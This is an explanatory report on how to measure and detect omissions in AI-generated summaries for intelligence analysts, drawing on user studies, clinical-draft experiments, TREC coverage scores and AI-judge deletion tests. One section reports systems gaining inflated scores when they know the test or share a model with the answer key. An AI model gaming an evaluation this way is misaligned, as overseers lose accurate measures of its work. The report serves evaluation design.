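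On average, participants clicked to open the full summary 0.97 times per session. They reworded their searches 4.27 times, so they got roughly five summaries per session and left about four in five half closed. They opened 3.83 search results per session with the summaries and 4.67 without, a difference that could be due to chance. One participant never noticed the summary. Another, who preferred the version without it, wouldn't trust the summary without checking it, "so it feels redundant". That is a fair objection to any summary whose reader has to check everything.

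Earlier findings are similar but not uniform. Schott and colleagues cite several studies in which people who used AI search tools visited fewer primary sources, but in an eye-tracking study, Google's AI summaries drew people's attention without changing how often they clicked on results. None of this research measures how analysts behave when they are accountable for a product. Volunteers in a ten-minute search lose nothing by leaving a summary closed. Still, if people don't open the second half of a five-sentence paragraph, few are likely to work through a list of 340 reports unless they are assigned to do it.

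### Relying on a summary without noticing it

Readers could decide when to look beyond a summary if they knew how much it had shaped their view, but Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *First Impressions* that people often underestimate its influence. In their preregistered experiment, 278 people rated four products, including a camera and a dog leash, on five-point scales. They rated each product after reading the seller's description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers rewrote the summaries so that each had a positive and a negative version covering the same features.

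The AI summary moved people's attitudes an average of 0.64 points in the direction it leaned, although about half of the individual ratings didn't change. Participants consistently ranked the customer reviews as more helpful than the summary, even though the summary sometimes influenced them more. The summary had more effect when people read it before the reviews. The reviews had about the same effect whether people read them first or second, and they could overturn a first impression.

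This gives links some support, because it suggests that the underlying text can correct a summary. But the experiment showed everyone the reviews, while the reader of an intelligence summary has to choose to open the reports, and the links lead only to reports included in the summary. Choosing a dog leash is also a poor model of a warning decision, so the experiment is mainly useful as evidence that readers' own accounts of what influenced them are unreliable. A survey of analysts therefore wouldn't be a good way for an agency to find out how much they depend on machine summaries.

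### Physicians and faulty drafts

The most direct evidence on whether professionals notice an omission comes from a medical study, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), which is separate from the same group's audit of medical scribes. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites reviewed 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" it in the simulation.

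Four of the drafts were faulty. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors as a typo in a drug's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply about stomach viruses to a message describing a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians (65% to 75%) failed to deal adequately with the fault in each of four drafts. Five caught the missed ketoacidosis. Only one physician corrected all four drafts. Seven to nine sent each draft unedited, so at least four others edited it but left the fault in place. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts safe to use.

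Fox and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people catch omissions about as often as factual errors, while AI judges are much worse at catching omissions. With 20 physicians and four faults, the experiment was too small to detect a modest difference between the physicians' rates for omissions and factual errors. The finding that they caught both kinds of fault at a low rate is better supported.

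For an intelligence reader, 25% to 35% is probably optimistic. The physicians had the patient's message in front of them, which is equivalent to a perfect link to a source only a few lines long. They could also tell from their training what was missing, since a doctor who reads a textbook description of ketoacidosis knows that the reply should mention it. A reader whose summary omits one report out of 400 hasn't seen that report and can't infer from expertise that it exists. But the setting may have lowered the physicians' rate, because no real patient was at risk and they may have taken less care than usual.

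Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 sound drafts made the physicians less attentive, since people grow complacent as a system becomes more reliable. If so, readers will become less likely to notice an omission as summaries improve, which is a reason to measure omissions separately instead of relying on readers to report them.

### Why people overlook what is missing

Psychologists documented this kind of failure long before language models. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used diagrams that sort the reasons a car fails to start into branches, such as faults in the fuel system, with a catch-all branch for every other problem. People estimated how often each branch was to blame. Some saw a diagram with whole branches removed, so their estimates for the catch-all should have risen to cover the missing causes. Instead, the paper reports, people were "quite insensitive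 to what had been left out".

Richards Heuer, who wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, brought findings like this one into the profession. He uses the fault-tree experiment in the chapter *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence* of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), where he warns that "we seldom take the absence of evidence into account". The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) lists the failure to recognise missing information among the well-documented weaknesses of human judgment. Heuer was thinking mainly of evidence that nobody had collected, but the same weakness applies when the agency has the evidence and a summary omits it. The summary's readers are then worse off than the people in the experiment, because most drivers could have thought of a missing cause themselves, while the readers can't recall a report they never saw.

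If an agency mentions uncited reports only in a line at the end of a summary, such as "The model did not cite another 340 reports", that line would work like the experiment's catch-all branch, and readers would probably give it too little weight. A breakdown by region or collector would be harder to overlook because it shows what is missing. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it into two. Similarly, a summary that spreads one crisis over two headings might make everything else look less important than the reporting suggests.

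### What links do well

The strong argument for links is that they help readers catch invented claims. A reader who doubts a sentence can click its link and check the source in about a minute, instead of searching 400 reports. If one claim in ten were invented, a reader who checked ten claims at random would come across at least one invented claim about 65% of the time, and one who checked twenty would do so 88% of the time. Links may also prevent some inventions, since a system can delete any sentence for which it finds no supporting passage.

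The evidence from analysts is encouraging but thin. Harrison and colleagues gave five analysts five linked summaries, three of which contained two invented sentences each. The analysts noticed the invented sentences in many cases, and one liked being able to judge a sentence's accuracy against its source. The team didn't report a detection rate or compare the results with summaries that had no links, so it's unclear how much the links helped.

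None of this applies directly to omissions. Neither ten nor sixty spot checks of the example summary would find any of the four missing items. One of the five analysts wrote, "It almost feels like I'm missing a lot of information," and the links gave no way to find out whether that was true. Links can help indirectly. A reader who opens a report to check one claim may notice something else in it. Links are also needed to list the uncited reports, and readers could use the time links save to read some of those reports at random.

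Links could also do some harm if an agency required one for every sentence, because some key facts don't appear in any single report. If a military radio station transmits every day for a year and then falls silent, its silence may be the most important fact of the week, but a system that deletes unlinked sentences would remove it.

A fairly simple experiment could directly test how much a list of uncited reports helps analysts notice omissions. Researchers could give analysts linked summaries, half of them with one key item removed, and show the list to only some of the analysts. The software would log which links and reports each analyst opened. Researchers would then compare detection rates with and without the list, and use the complete summaries to measure the false-alarm rate. Nobody appears to have published such a test with intelligence analysts.

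## Coverage scores: evaluations with an answer key written by people

Unlike links, which start from the sentences in a summary, a coverage score starts from the source reports. Someone first lists what the summary should contain, and that list then serves as the answer key for checking the summary.

### How the score works

An assessor reads the request and the source reports, then writes a fact list of key items, each as a short statement or a question with its answer. A person or an AI judge marks each item that the summary contains. Coverage is the share of items marked, which is 0.80 for the example summary.

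This treats every item as equally important. A weighted version gives each item a weight:

weighted coverage = total weight of the key items in the summary ÷ total weight of all key items

Suppose one of the 20 items is that a frigate's crew has loaded live missiles. The assessor gives it a weight of 5 and the other 19 items a weight of 1 each, so the total is 24. If the missiles are among the four omissions, weighted coverage is 16 ÷ 24, or 0.67. If the summary reports the missiles and omits four minor items, weighted coverage is 20 ÷ 24, or 0.83. Plain coverage is 0.80 in both cases.

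The weight of 5 is a judgment, and a weight of 20 would give 0.41 and 0.90 instead. Even with weighting, minor items can make up for a critical one. With a weight of 5, a summary that omits only the missiles scores 19 ÷ 24, the same as one that reports the missiles but omits five minor items. An agency would do better to count omissions of critical items separately.

### The Pyramid method

Weighting facts in an answer key goes back to the Pyramid method (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004). *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem that led to it. Evaluators used to compare a machine summary with one written by a person, but different people wrote markedly different summaries of the same material.

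In the Pyramid method, several people summarise the same documents. Evaluators break these summaries into short facts and weight each fact by the number of summaries that include it. In one example, four people summarised news about the Lockerbie bombing. All four wrote that two Libyans were accused, so that fact has a weight of 4. The year of the indictment, 1991, appears in three of the summaries and has a weight of 3.

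These weights measure agreement among writers, which is a reasonable guide to importance in news but could be a poor one in warning intelligence. If only one analyst in four sees why an odd report matters, the method gives that report the lowest weight.

### ARGUE: two measures for one report

Mayfield and colleagues built ARGUE, a framework for evaluating machine-written reports that respond to a detailed request. The request states who is asking, what they already know and what the report must contain. Assessors write each key item as a question with a set of acceptable answers, and link each answer to the documents that contain it. ARGUE then produces two scores.

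- *Nugget recall* is coverage with a condition attached. It is the share of questions that the report answers correctly while citing a document that supports the answer.
- *Sentence precision* is the share of the report's scored sentences that have accurate citations. An unsupported claim lowers it. A correctly cited fact that isn't on the list has no effect, because Mayfield and colleagues regard the list as one assessor's opinion of what matters.

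Their worked example shows how much the two can differ. A Hollywood reporter asks when *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame* were each the highest-grossing film, and what the studios did to bring audiences back. The machine's report has 16 sentences. Eleven don't count towards precision, for example because they are introductory or repeat an earlier claim. The other five are all correct, so precision is 5 ÷ 5, or 1.0.

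The answer key has five questions, and the report answers three, so recall is 0.6. The two missing answers are the years in which *Avatar* first took the title and won it back, which the reporter had explicitly asked for. The report concludes only that both films held the title "at different points in time", which a reader could mistake for an answer.

ARGUE suits intelligence summaries in some respects. Mayfield and colleagues say it works better for reports that inform an analyst than for reports that produce new analysis. Assessors can add an item for information that the reader requested but the documents lack, so a report earns credit if it states that the information is missing. However, the framework assumes that the documents are true, which an intelligence service can't do.

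### Three TREC tracks

TREC, which the standards institute NIST runs, has scored machine reports against answer keys in several tracks, each with its own task.

*Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which systems wrote English reports from millions of news articles in Chinese, Persian or Russian. RAGTIME replaced the pilot the next year. Its systems searched about four million articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026). Eleven of RAGTIME's problem statements came in two versions that gave the person asking different backgrounds, so the track took into account that what counts as complete depends on the reader.

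The third is the RAG track, named after retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and then writes from them. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report its results in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*. The track sorts key items into "vital" and "okay", and its main score is the share of vital items that an answer fully covers, which gives okay items a weight of zero.

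| Track | Task | Requests | Requests scored by people | Best coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuCLIR 2024 | English report from news in one foreign language | 59 | 20 or 21 per language | Below 0.5 |
| RAGTIME 2025 | English report of up to 2,000 characters from news in four languages | 61 | 34 | 0.23 |
| RAG 2025 | Answer of up to 400 words from a web collection | 105 | 22 | 0.39 (vital items) |

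The scores aren't comparable between rows, because RAGTIME gave credit for a fact only if every document cited for the sentence fully supported it, while the RAG track scored citations separately. Some facts that were in the RAGTIME reports therefore earned no credit. A mistake in sending out the work also left about a third of RAGTIME's citation judgments unmade, and the organisers filled them in with a strict AI judge. For both reasons, true coverage in RAGTIME may be somewhat higher than 0.23.

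Even so, the best systems left out most of what the assessors wanted. A system from the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, which ran the study of analysts' memories, had the highest coverage in RAGTIME and the second-highest in the RAG track's hand-scored results, at 0.37.

The RAG track also shows why such reports look finished. Each request breaks down into subtopics, and a subtopic counts as covered if the answer fully includes at least one of its key items. The leading system covered 70% of the subtopics but only 39% of the vital items. A reader comparing its answers with the requests would find something on most subtopics. Machine-written situation reports gave the same impression in Kumar's study.

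In the NeuCLIR pilot, the best systems scored close to 0.9 on the main ARGUE measure, which is based on precision, yet answered fewer than half of the questions. Lawrie and colleagues similarly conclude from RAGTIME that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem and coverage is not.

Length explains part of the shortfall. A RAGTIME report had about 300 words to answer an average of 16 questions. When the limit was raised to 10,000 characters, the best coverage score from an AI judge rose from 0.50 to 0.64. People didn't score the longer reports because that would have cost too much.

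These results come from 2025 systems writing about public news, and newer models may do better. Most of the systems also had to search huge collections, whereas a daily intelligence summariser often works from reports already selected for it. One RAG task was closer to this, because it gave teams a ranked list of passages to write from. The best hand-scored system in that task, from the IDA team, included 29% of the vital items, so finding the documents is probably not the only difficulty.

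### Omissions in the answer key

People who write answer keys leave things out too. In the NeuCLIR pilot, where each list had about 14 questions, assessors noted every supported fact in a report that should have been on the list but wasn't. They found an average of 1.57 such facts per report for Chinese, 1.89 for Persian and 0.55 for Russian.

In the running example, suppose the assessor lists only 18 of the 20 key items. If the summary also omits the two unlisted items, it scores 16 ÷ 18, or 0.89, which is higher than the 0.80 it would score against all 20. If the summary includes them, it scores 14 ÷ 18, or 0.78. The first case is more worrying because the assessor and the model have missed the same items, which raises the score.

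The way TREC collects documents makes this more likely. Nobody can read four million articles, so RAGTIME's assessors read a pool of documents that the competing systems had cited or ranked near the top of their searches. A crucial article that every system missed would probably never have reached an assessor. An agency could avoid this by testing on a set small enough to read in full. At two minutes each, one analyst could read the example's 400 reports in just over 13 hours.

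An answer key for intelligence summaries should list each disagreement between sources as a separate item. RAGTIME gave full credit for any one of the acceptable answers to a question. Under that rule, if one report counts 40 vehicles in a convoy and another counts 90, a summary that gives either number would earn full marks, but its reader would not learn that the sources disagree.

### Letting a machine do the matching

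Marking a summary against a finished list is slow work for people. RAGTIME's assessors checked 24,399 report sentences. An AI judge could do the marking instead, and in the RAG track, people and an AI judge marked some of the same answers against the same lists. The leading system scored 0.39 when marked by people and 0.48 when marked by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences' system scored 0.37 with people and 0.50 with GPT-4.1.

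The AI judge scored too generously, which is a serious fault here because nobody will look for an omission that the judge has wrongly marked as covered. The RAGTIME organisers used an older open model, Llama 3 70B, as their judge. It gave 0.498 to the system that people scored at 0.227, although its greater leniency about citations may account for part of that difference.

An AI judge does better at ranking systems. Researchers measure how well its ranking agrees with people's using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two rankings order every pair of systems the same way and 0 if they agree on only half of the pairs. On RAGTIME's coverage scores, τ was 0.549, so the AI judge and the people agreed on roughly 77% of pairs. That is good enough to separate strong systems from weak ones, but not to choose between two systems of similar quality.

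An August 2026 study of meeting summaries was more favourable. Its AI judge matched human levels of agreement on completeness. But a meeting is one conversation, while intelligence summaries draw on many separate reports. An agency that uses an AI judge should have people mark a sample of the same summaries to learn how far to correct the judge's scores.

### Letting a machine write the list

A machine can easily list facts, but it also has to select the ones that matter. In RAGTIME's trial run, people highlighted useful passages and a language model turned them into questions, an average of 146 per request. In the main evaluation, people wrote the questions themselves, an average of 16 per request.

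The RAG track used a program called AutoNuggetizer. Four language models each extracted possible key items from the relevant documents, and GPT-4.1 merged their lists and marked each item as "vital" or "okay". NIST's assessors then edited the lists by hand, so even the track's hand-scored results depend on lists drafted by language models. Editing a draft saves work, but an editor may be less likely to notice a missing item than a wrong one, just as a reader of a summary is.

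Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DoGMaTiQ*, focus on selecting the questions. Their program summarises each document, writes up to six questions about it, merges duplicates and keeps the best 20. It chooses them on 19 criteria, such as relevance and fit with the reader's role, using a classifier trained partly on questions written by people.

The team had the same AI judge score RAGTIME reports with different lists, then compared each ranking of the systems with the ranking from human-written lists. DoGMaTiQ's lists gave a τ of 0.734. Choosing 20 of the candidate questions at random gave 0.591, and choosing the ones that came up most often gave 0.541. The last result suggests that frequency is not a reliable sign of importance. The Pyramid method also treats frequency as importance, but it counts writers, while this test mainly counted repeated questions.

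DoGMaTiQ with an AI judge reached 0.505 when compared with scores produced entirely by people, while human-written lists with the same judge reached 0.578. Replacing the human list therefore reduced agreement less than replacing the human markers already had, which might suggest that writing the list is easier to automate than marking.

I don't think it is, because a ranking averages over many requests. Li and colleagues found that scores for individual requests varied widely between human and machine lists. They also compared the two lists for one request, about a meteorite that fell near Murchison in Australia. Only two of the ten human-written questions had a near-equivalent on the machine's list. The other eight were different questions on similar topics. Lists that differ this much may still produce the same ranking of systems, but they would identify different omissions in a particular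 summary.

High agreement between automatic and manual assessments can also depend on the weak systems, which are easy to rank. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 75 systems by Clarke and Dietz, in which agreement was 0.89 for all the systems but 0.51 for the top 20. The lower figure is more relevant to an agency choosing between two leading products.

One checklist can cover a whole type of document, which avoids writing a new list each time. Gavel uses this approach for summaries of legal cases. Checklists suit law because cases share elements such as parties, claims and rulings. An agency could write a similar one for routine reporting on military movements, with entries for units, places, dates and the reliability of the source. It would catch a missing date, but not the omission of a kind of fact that nobody had thought to include.

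### When the system knows the test

A coverage score is only informative if the system had to find the key items itself. In an experiment from January 2026, a system with knowledge of the test raised its recall from 0.27 to 0.33 and its citation support from 0.83 to 0.99. On a list of 20 items, the gain in recall is about one extra item.

A system can gain an unintended advantage when it runs on the same model that wrote the answer key. Ten of the RAGTIME entries used Crucible, a report writer that drafts its own list of questions and looks for sentences that answer them. These entries ran on Llama, and when Li and colleagues also used Llama to write the answer key, the entries got inflated scores and agreement with the ranking from human-written lists dropped to 0.319. Li and colleagues attribute much of the drop to this overlap, because agreement didn't drop that way when Claude, a model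 from a different developer, wrote the key.

For an agency, this means keeping the test requests and answer keys away from vendors and replacing them regularly. It also means the model that writes the summaries shouldn't write or mark the test. For the same reason, Mayfield and colleagues recommend that people create the answer key.

### No answer key for today's reports

Coverage scores are limited in daily use mainly because nobody has an answer key for this morning's reporting. To write one, an analyst would have to read all 400 reports, and could then write the summary without the model. A coverage score therefore shows how a system performed on past requests, but not whether the summary a reader has just received is complete.

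A system's coverage on a given day can be far from its average. Suppose a system drops each key item with a probability of one in five, independently of the others, so that its average coverage is 0.80. With 20 key items a day, its summary would include 14 or fewer about one day in five, and all 20 only about one day in 87. A reader could not tell from the average which days' summaries had left out the most.

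The average can also go out of date, because a vendor may update the model or a crisis may change the mix of reporting. If the test used intercepts about one region and the summariser now handles police reports from another, the old score is weak evidence of how well it does the new task.

A test is still worth the effort when an agency is choosing a summariser or deciding whether to accept an update. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that about ten requests are enough to rank systems reliably. If each request came with 400 reports, one analyst would need about 133 hours, or a little over three working weeks, to read the reports for all ten. Separate teams could independently write keys for the same two or three requests to show how much the score depends on who wrote the key.

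## Deletion experiments: can a model notice that a fact is missing?

Nobody has an answer key for new reports, so an agency might give an AI judge the reports and the summary and ask it what is missing. Deletion experiments test whether a model can answer that question. Researchers delete a fact from a text they know to be complete and ask a model to find the gap. Because they know what they removed, they can easily mark the answer. They also give the model intact texts to see how often it raises a false alarm, and often texts with an invented fact to see whether it finds additions more easily than gaps.

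### AbsenceBench: missing lines in a copied text

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) kept the task as simple as they could, giving 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and asking for the deleted lines. The 4,302 test cases were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. Each original and its copy together averaged about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

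They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of listed lines that really were missing) with recall (the share of missing lines that the model listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model scored on recall alone could get a perfect score by copying out the whole original. If a tenth of the lines were deleted, this would give a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.10, and so an F1 of 0.18.

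The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2% when allowed to reason before answering, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 69.6%. Both scored above 95% on the number sequences, but no model scored above 40% on the code. When the researchers inserted stray lines into poems and code instead of deleting lines, the three models given this test found almost all of the insertions in the poems and scored at least 86.2% on the code. Their scores on deletions were 56.9% lower on average.

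Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the parts of its input against each other. A model can attend to an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves no position to attend to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. The score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and that of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from 40.2% to 62.1%. The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows where to look, which makes the task easier for any reader. The marker isn't a practical remedy, since placing it requires already knowing where the omission is.

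Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. That matters for a good summariser, whose output may have only one or two gaps.

These results are for models from the first half of 2025. The same models top the ranking on the benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, so it doesn't show how much newer models have improved. The task also differs from checking a summary. An ordinary program that compares two files could find every deleted line, just as a program can list the reports that a summary doesn't cite. No such program can compare a summary with its sources, because the summary rewords them and deliberately omits most of their content.

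### Medical notes with a known gap

Fox and colleagues ran the harder version in their August 2026 study of AI judges, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. The source is the transcript of a medical consultation, and the summary is the clinical note.

The researchers first needed complete notes, but the clinicians' notes had gaps. So a model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and three further model passes checked the list for unsupported, trivial or leaked items. In a test on consultations the team had written, this method recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the human authors' lists. A model then repaired each clinician's note to match its list, and the researchers deleted one fact from a copy of each repaired note.

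About a third of the facts in the repaired notes appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of attempts failed verification, mostly because the fact remained somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. They therefore built three kinds of omission: 150 that left no trace of the fact, 86 that left a fragment and 57 in which the note still stated the fact elsewhere. For comparison, they made 202 notes with an added or altered fact and kept 112 intact notes as "clean twins".

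### Eight judges, close to chance

The researchers made the eight judges by combining three choices. The prompt asked either whether the transcript supported the note, or whether the transcript supported the note and the note included everything important. The judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. The researchers either asked it once or asked it eight times and combined the answers.

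They measured *paired discrimination*, which is how often a judge scores the flawed note below its clean twin, with ties counting half:

paired discrimination = (pairs with the flawed note lower + half of the ties) ÷ all pairs

One judge rated the flawed note lower in 27% of the omission pairs and tied the two notes in 63%. Counting each tie as half, it scores 0.27 + 0.315 = 0.585, compared with 0.50 for random guessing.

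The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Even the best judge was at chance (0.526) when the note restated the deleted fact elsewhere.

Paired tests overstate how well a judge would do in real use, where there is no complete version of the note to compare against. When the judges saw one note at a time, the two that gave yes-or-no answers on support and completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones. The best judge that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference small enough to be noise.

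All eight designs used one model from OpenAI's GPT family. When the researchers ran two of them on a Gemini model, the gap between omissions and other errors remained, but one design showed a modest ability to detect omissions, flagging 19% to 21% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the complete ones. The Gemini model couldn't be run without reasoning, so the improvement may come from the reasoning or from the model. An agency should test the model it plans to use instead of assuming that every plain judge is near chance.

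### Remedies that made the judge more suspicious

The obvious response is to ask the judge more carefully. Fox and colleagues tried five ways of doing so.

Adding completeness to the judge's instructions increased detection of missing facts in every comparison, but it also increased false alarms. Asking for a score instead of a yes or no lowered both. Asking the judge eight times helped least. These changes mostly affected how readily the judge flagged a note and barely improved its ability to tell complete notes from incomplete ones.

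For the fourth remedy, they reworded the prompt of a judge that their own company uses in production. The original prompt said that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an explicit instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%, and false alarms stayed at 12.1% throughout. This was the only wording change that improved detection with no visible drawback, though a check that flags about one in eight complete notes is still poor.

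Finally, they had an optimiser rewrite the prompts, keeping a rewrite when it scored better on a set of examples. Its best version of one prompt gained 5.2 points on those examples but scored 2.3 points lower than the original on consultations outside that set. An agency that tunes a checker on a few dozen summaries could easily run into the same problem, so it should set some summaries aside for a final test.

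### Checking against a fact list

The remedy that worked was to stop asking what was missing. The checker first lists the facts in the source and then looks for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues built a four-step pipeline to do this:

1. A model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation.
2. Another pass drops weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
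3. The model looks for each fact in the note and marks it as present, partly present or absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

It flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission (72 of 293) and 2.7% of the complete ones (3 of 112).

In an early run, the optimiser produced a single prompt that did the same work in one call, with instructions to list the facts and check them one by one. When allowed to reason, the judge using this prompt flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones.

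The prompt costs about 5 cents a note and the pipeline 45 cents. The prompt returns only a score, and any score below 10 counts as a flag. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, such as a penicillin allergy, so a reviewer can go straight to that line of the transcript instead of rereading all of it. For an intelligence reviewer with 400 reports, knowing which fact is missing could easily be worth the extra 40 cents.

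The fact list helps because, like the marker in AbsenceBench, it gives the model something specific to look for. But giving a plain judge the list and still asking for one overall score raised paired discrimination only from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate answer on each fact raised it to 0.79.

Averaging those answers made omissions much harder to detect. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, because one missing fact in 38 barely changes the average. At the same 2.1% false-alarm rate, the average caught 7.6% of the omissions in one test, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%. A coverage score is useful for comparing summarisers, but it is poor at detecting an omission in a single summary.

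When the note restated the missing fact elsewhere, the pipeline caught none of the 57 omissions and the prompt caught four. The remaining statement was nearly always under a different heading, so someone who read the whole note could still find it. The equivalent in an intelligence summary would be a warning sign that appears in a background paragraph but not in the key judgments, which might be the only part a busy reader sees.

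The pipeline was also worse than the plain judges at spotting invented facts, because adding one to a summary doesn't remove any of the listed facts. An agency using it would still need a separate check for faithfulness.

### How much room the judge had to think

The plain judges had no reasoning budget and a cap of 1,024 tokens on each answer. Fox and colleagues chose these settings to match what companies can afford when they check every note. A large reasoning budget raised one plain judge's paired discrimination from 0.57 to 0.67, closing nearly half the gap to the pipeline's 0.79. A judge with the fact list and a large reasoning budget reached 0.70.

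The low budget also weakens the evidence that prompt optimisation fails. The optimiser kept producing prompts that told the judge to list the facts first, but the judge never had enough room to do so, and the researchers didn't repeat the search with a larger budget. An agency that checks a few important summaries a day can use far more computation on each one than a company that checks thousands of notes, so a plain judge might work better for it than these results suggest.

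Reasoning didn't close the gap between omissions and other errors, though, because judges given more of it also got better at catching added and altered facts.

### Did the pipeline have an unfair advantage?

The pipeline lists facts from a transcript and checks them against a note. The researchers built the test the same way, using the same model to list the facts. The pipeline may therefore have done well because it and the test shared a standard for what belongs in a note.

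Fox and colleagues reply with three pieces of evidence. A simpler fact-list method, with different prompts and a different model listing the facts, reached about the same paired discrimination (0.80). The listing method had recovered nearly all of the facts human authors had written down. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best plain judge disagreed, without knowing which method had produced each verdict, and agreed with the pipeline every time.

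The simpler method's results are the best of these replies, because they rule out an advantage from shared prompts or a shared model. But that method also lists facts and checks them, so its results can't show that the test is fair to methods that work differently. The physician's verdict is weaker evidence than it looks, because the physician was Fox, the lead author, who also designed the study and ran the experiments.

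Fox works at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI output, and the study was carried out there. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary judges fail and that a better design works. However, the researchers reported that Composo's own production judge scored 0.52 on omissions, and they released the prompts and judgments so that others can check them. They also acknowledge that no outside clinician has confirmed that the deleted facts would count as documentation failures. Until one does, the detection rates are best read as a comparison between methods under one team's definition of an omission.

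### On real notes, the alarm thresholds failed

The researchers then ran their checks on 261 notes written by commercial scribes from their earlier census, which had recorded a verified omission in 87 of the notes and no problems in the other 174.

On the real notes, the prompt flagged 85.1% of those with an omission, but also 44.2% of those with no known fault. The pipeline flagged 51.7% and 22.4%, respectively. Complete constructed notes had nearly always received the top score of 10, so any lower score suggested an omission, but only 56% of the real notes with no known fault scored 10. The share of these notes that the prompt flagged also ranged from 30% to 71% across the three products.

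Some of these apparent false alarms may have been real omissions that the census missed. Real notes are also less complete than the repaired notes in the constructed test. When the researchers lowered the prompt's threshold to suit the real notes, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with an omission and 5.2% of the others. They didn't adjust the pipeline in the same way, so its performance after such an adjustment is unknown.

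The real notes are also better evidence on circularity than the replies above, because nobody had deleted anything from them. The pipeline flagged 45 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of them it named the same missing fact as the census. The researchers matched the facts by shared words and had also run the census, so the figure is only a rough guide.

An agency would therefore have to set the threshold on its own summaries, and set it again whenever it changed its summariser.

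### What the flags mean for 1,000 summaries

Consider an agency that screens 1,000 summaries, of which 333 have an omission. At 36.9% detection and 6.2% false alarms, the prompt flags about 123 of those 333, misses the other 210, and wrongly flags about 41 complete summaries. The assumed omission rate of one third is about twice the rate found among scribe notes in the census. The table gives the same calculation for the other results.

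| Check | Flawed, flagged | Sound, flagged | Flawed, missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, constructed notes | 123 | 41 | 210 |
| Pipeline, constructed notes | 82 | 18 | 251 |
| Prompt, real notes, original threshold | 283 | 295 | 50 |
| Pipeline, real notes, original rule | 172 | 149 | 161 |
| Prompt, real notes, new threshold | 107 | 35 | 226 |

With the figures in the first row, three in four flags are correct, so they are worth a reviewer's time. But 836 summaries pass unflagged, and 25% of them still have an omission, compared with 33% of all summaries. Labeling them "checked for completeness" would badly mislead the reader.

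If only 50 of the 1,000 summaries had an omission, the same prompt would flag about 18 of them along with 59 complete ones, so fewer than one flag in four would be correct. As summaries improve, a smaller share of the flags would be correct, even with the same checker.

### Agreeing on what is important

The pipeline raises a flag only when a *critical* fact is missing, so its results depend on who decides what is critical. Fox and colleagues first had two successive models from one developer grade the importance of 171 details without written guidance. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

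kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two models gave the same grade to 66% of the details. Chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement, so kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was only 0.18.

The researchers then wrote a rubric. A grader asks whether a competent doctor might act differently if the note were wrong about a fact, and then whether the error would remove a safeguard, such as an allergy warning. If either answer is yes, the fact is critical. If the error would only weaken the note as a record, the fact is supporting. Any other fact is peripheral. When in doubt, the grader chooses the lower grade.

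With the rubric, kappa rose to 0.66. Not all of the increase came from the rubric, because this comparison also used models from two different developers and a larger set of 683 details. With a design closer to the original, kappa was 0.50 to 0.56, still a large improvement. An independent clinician who applied the rubric to 12 findings gave the same grade for nine and was one grade away on the other three.

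Two graders can agree perfectly when using a rubric and still both be too strict. The rubric raised the share of facts that one model graded as critical from 51% to 64%. When Fox reviewed ten of the facts that had triggered the pipeline's rule, he called only one critical at first, and six after looking at more context.

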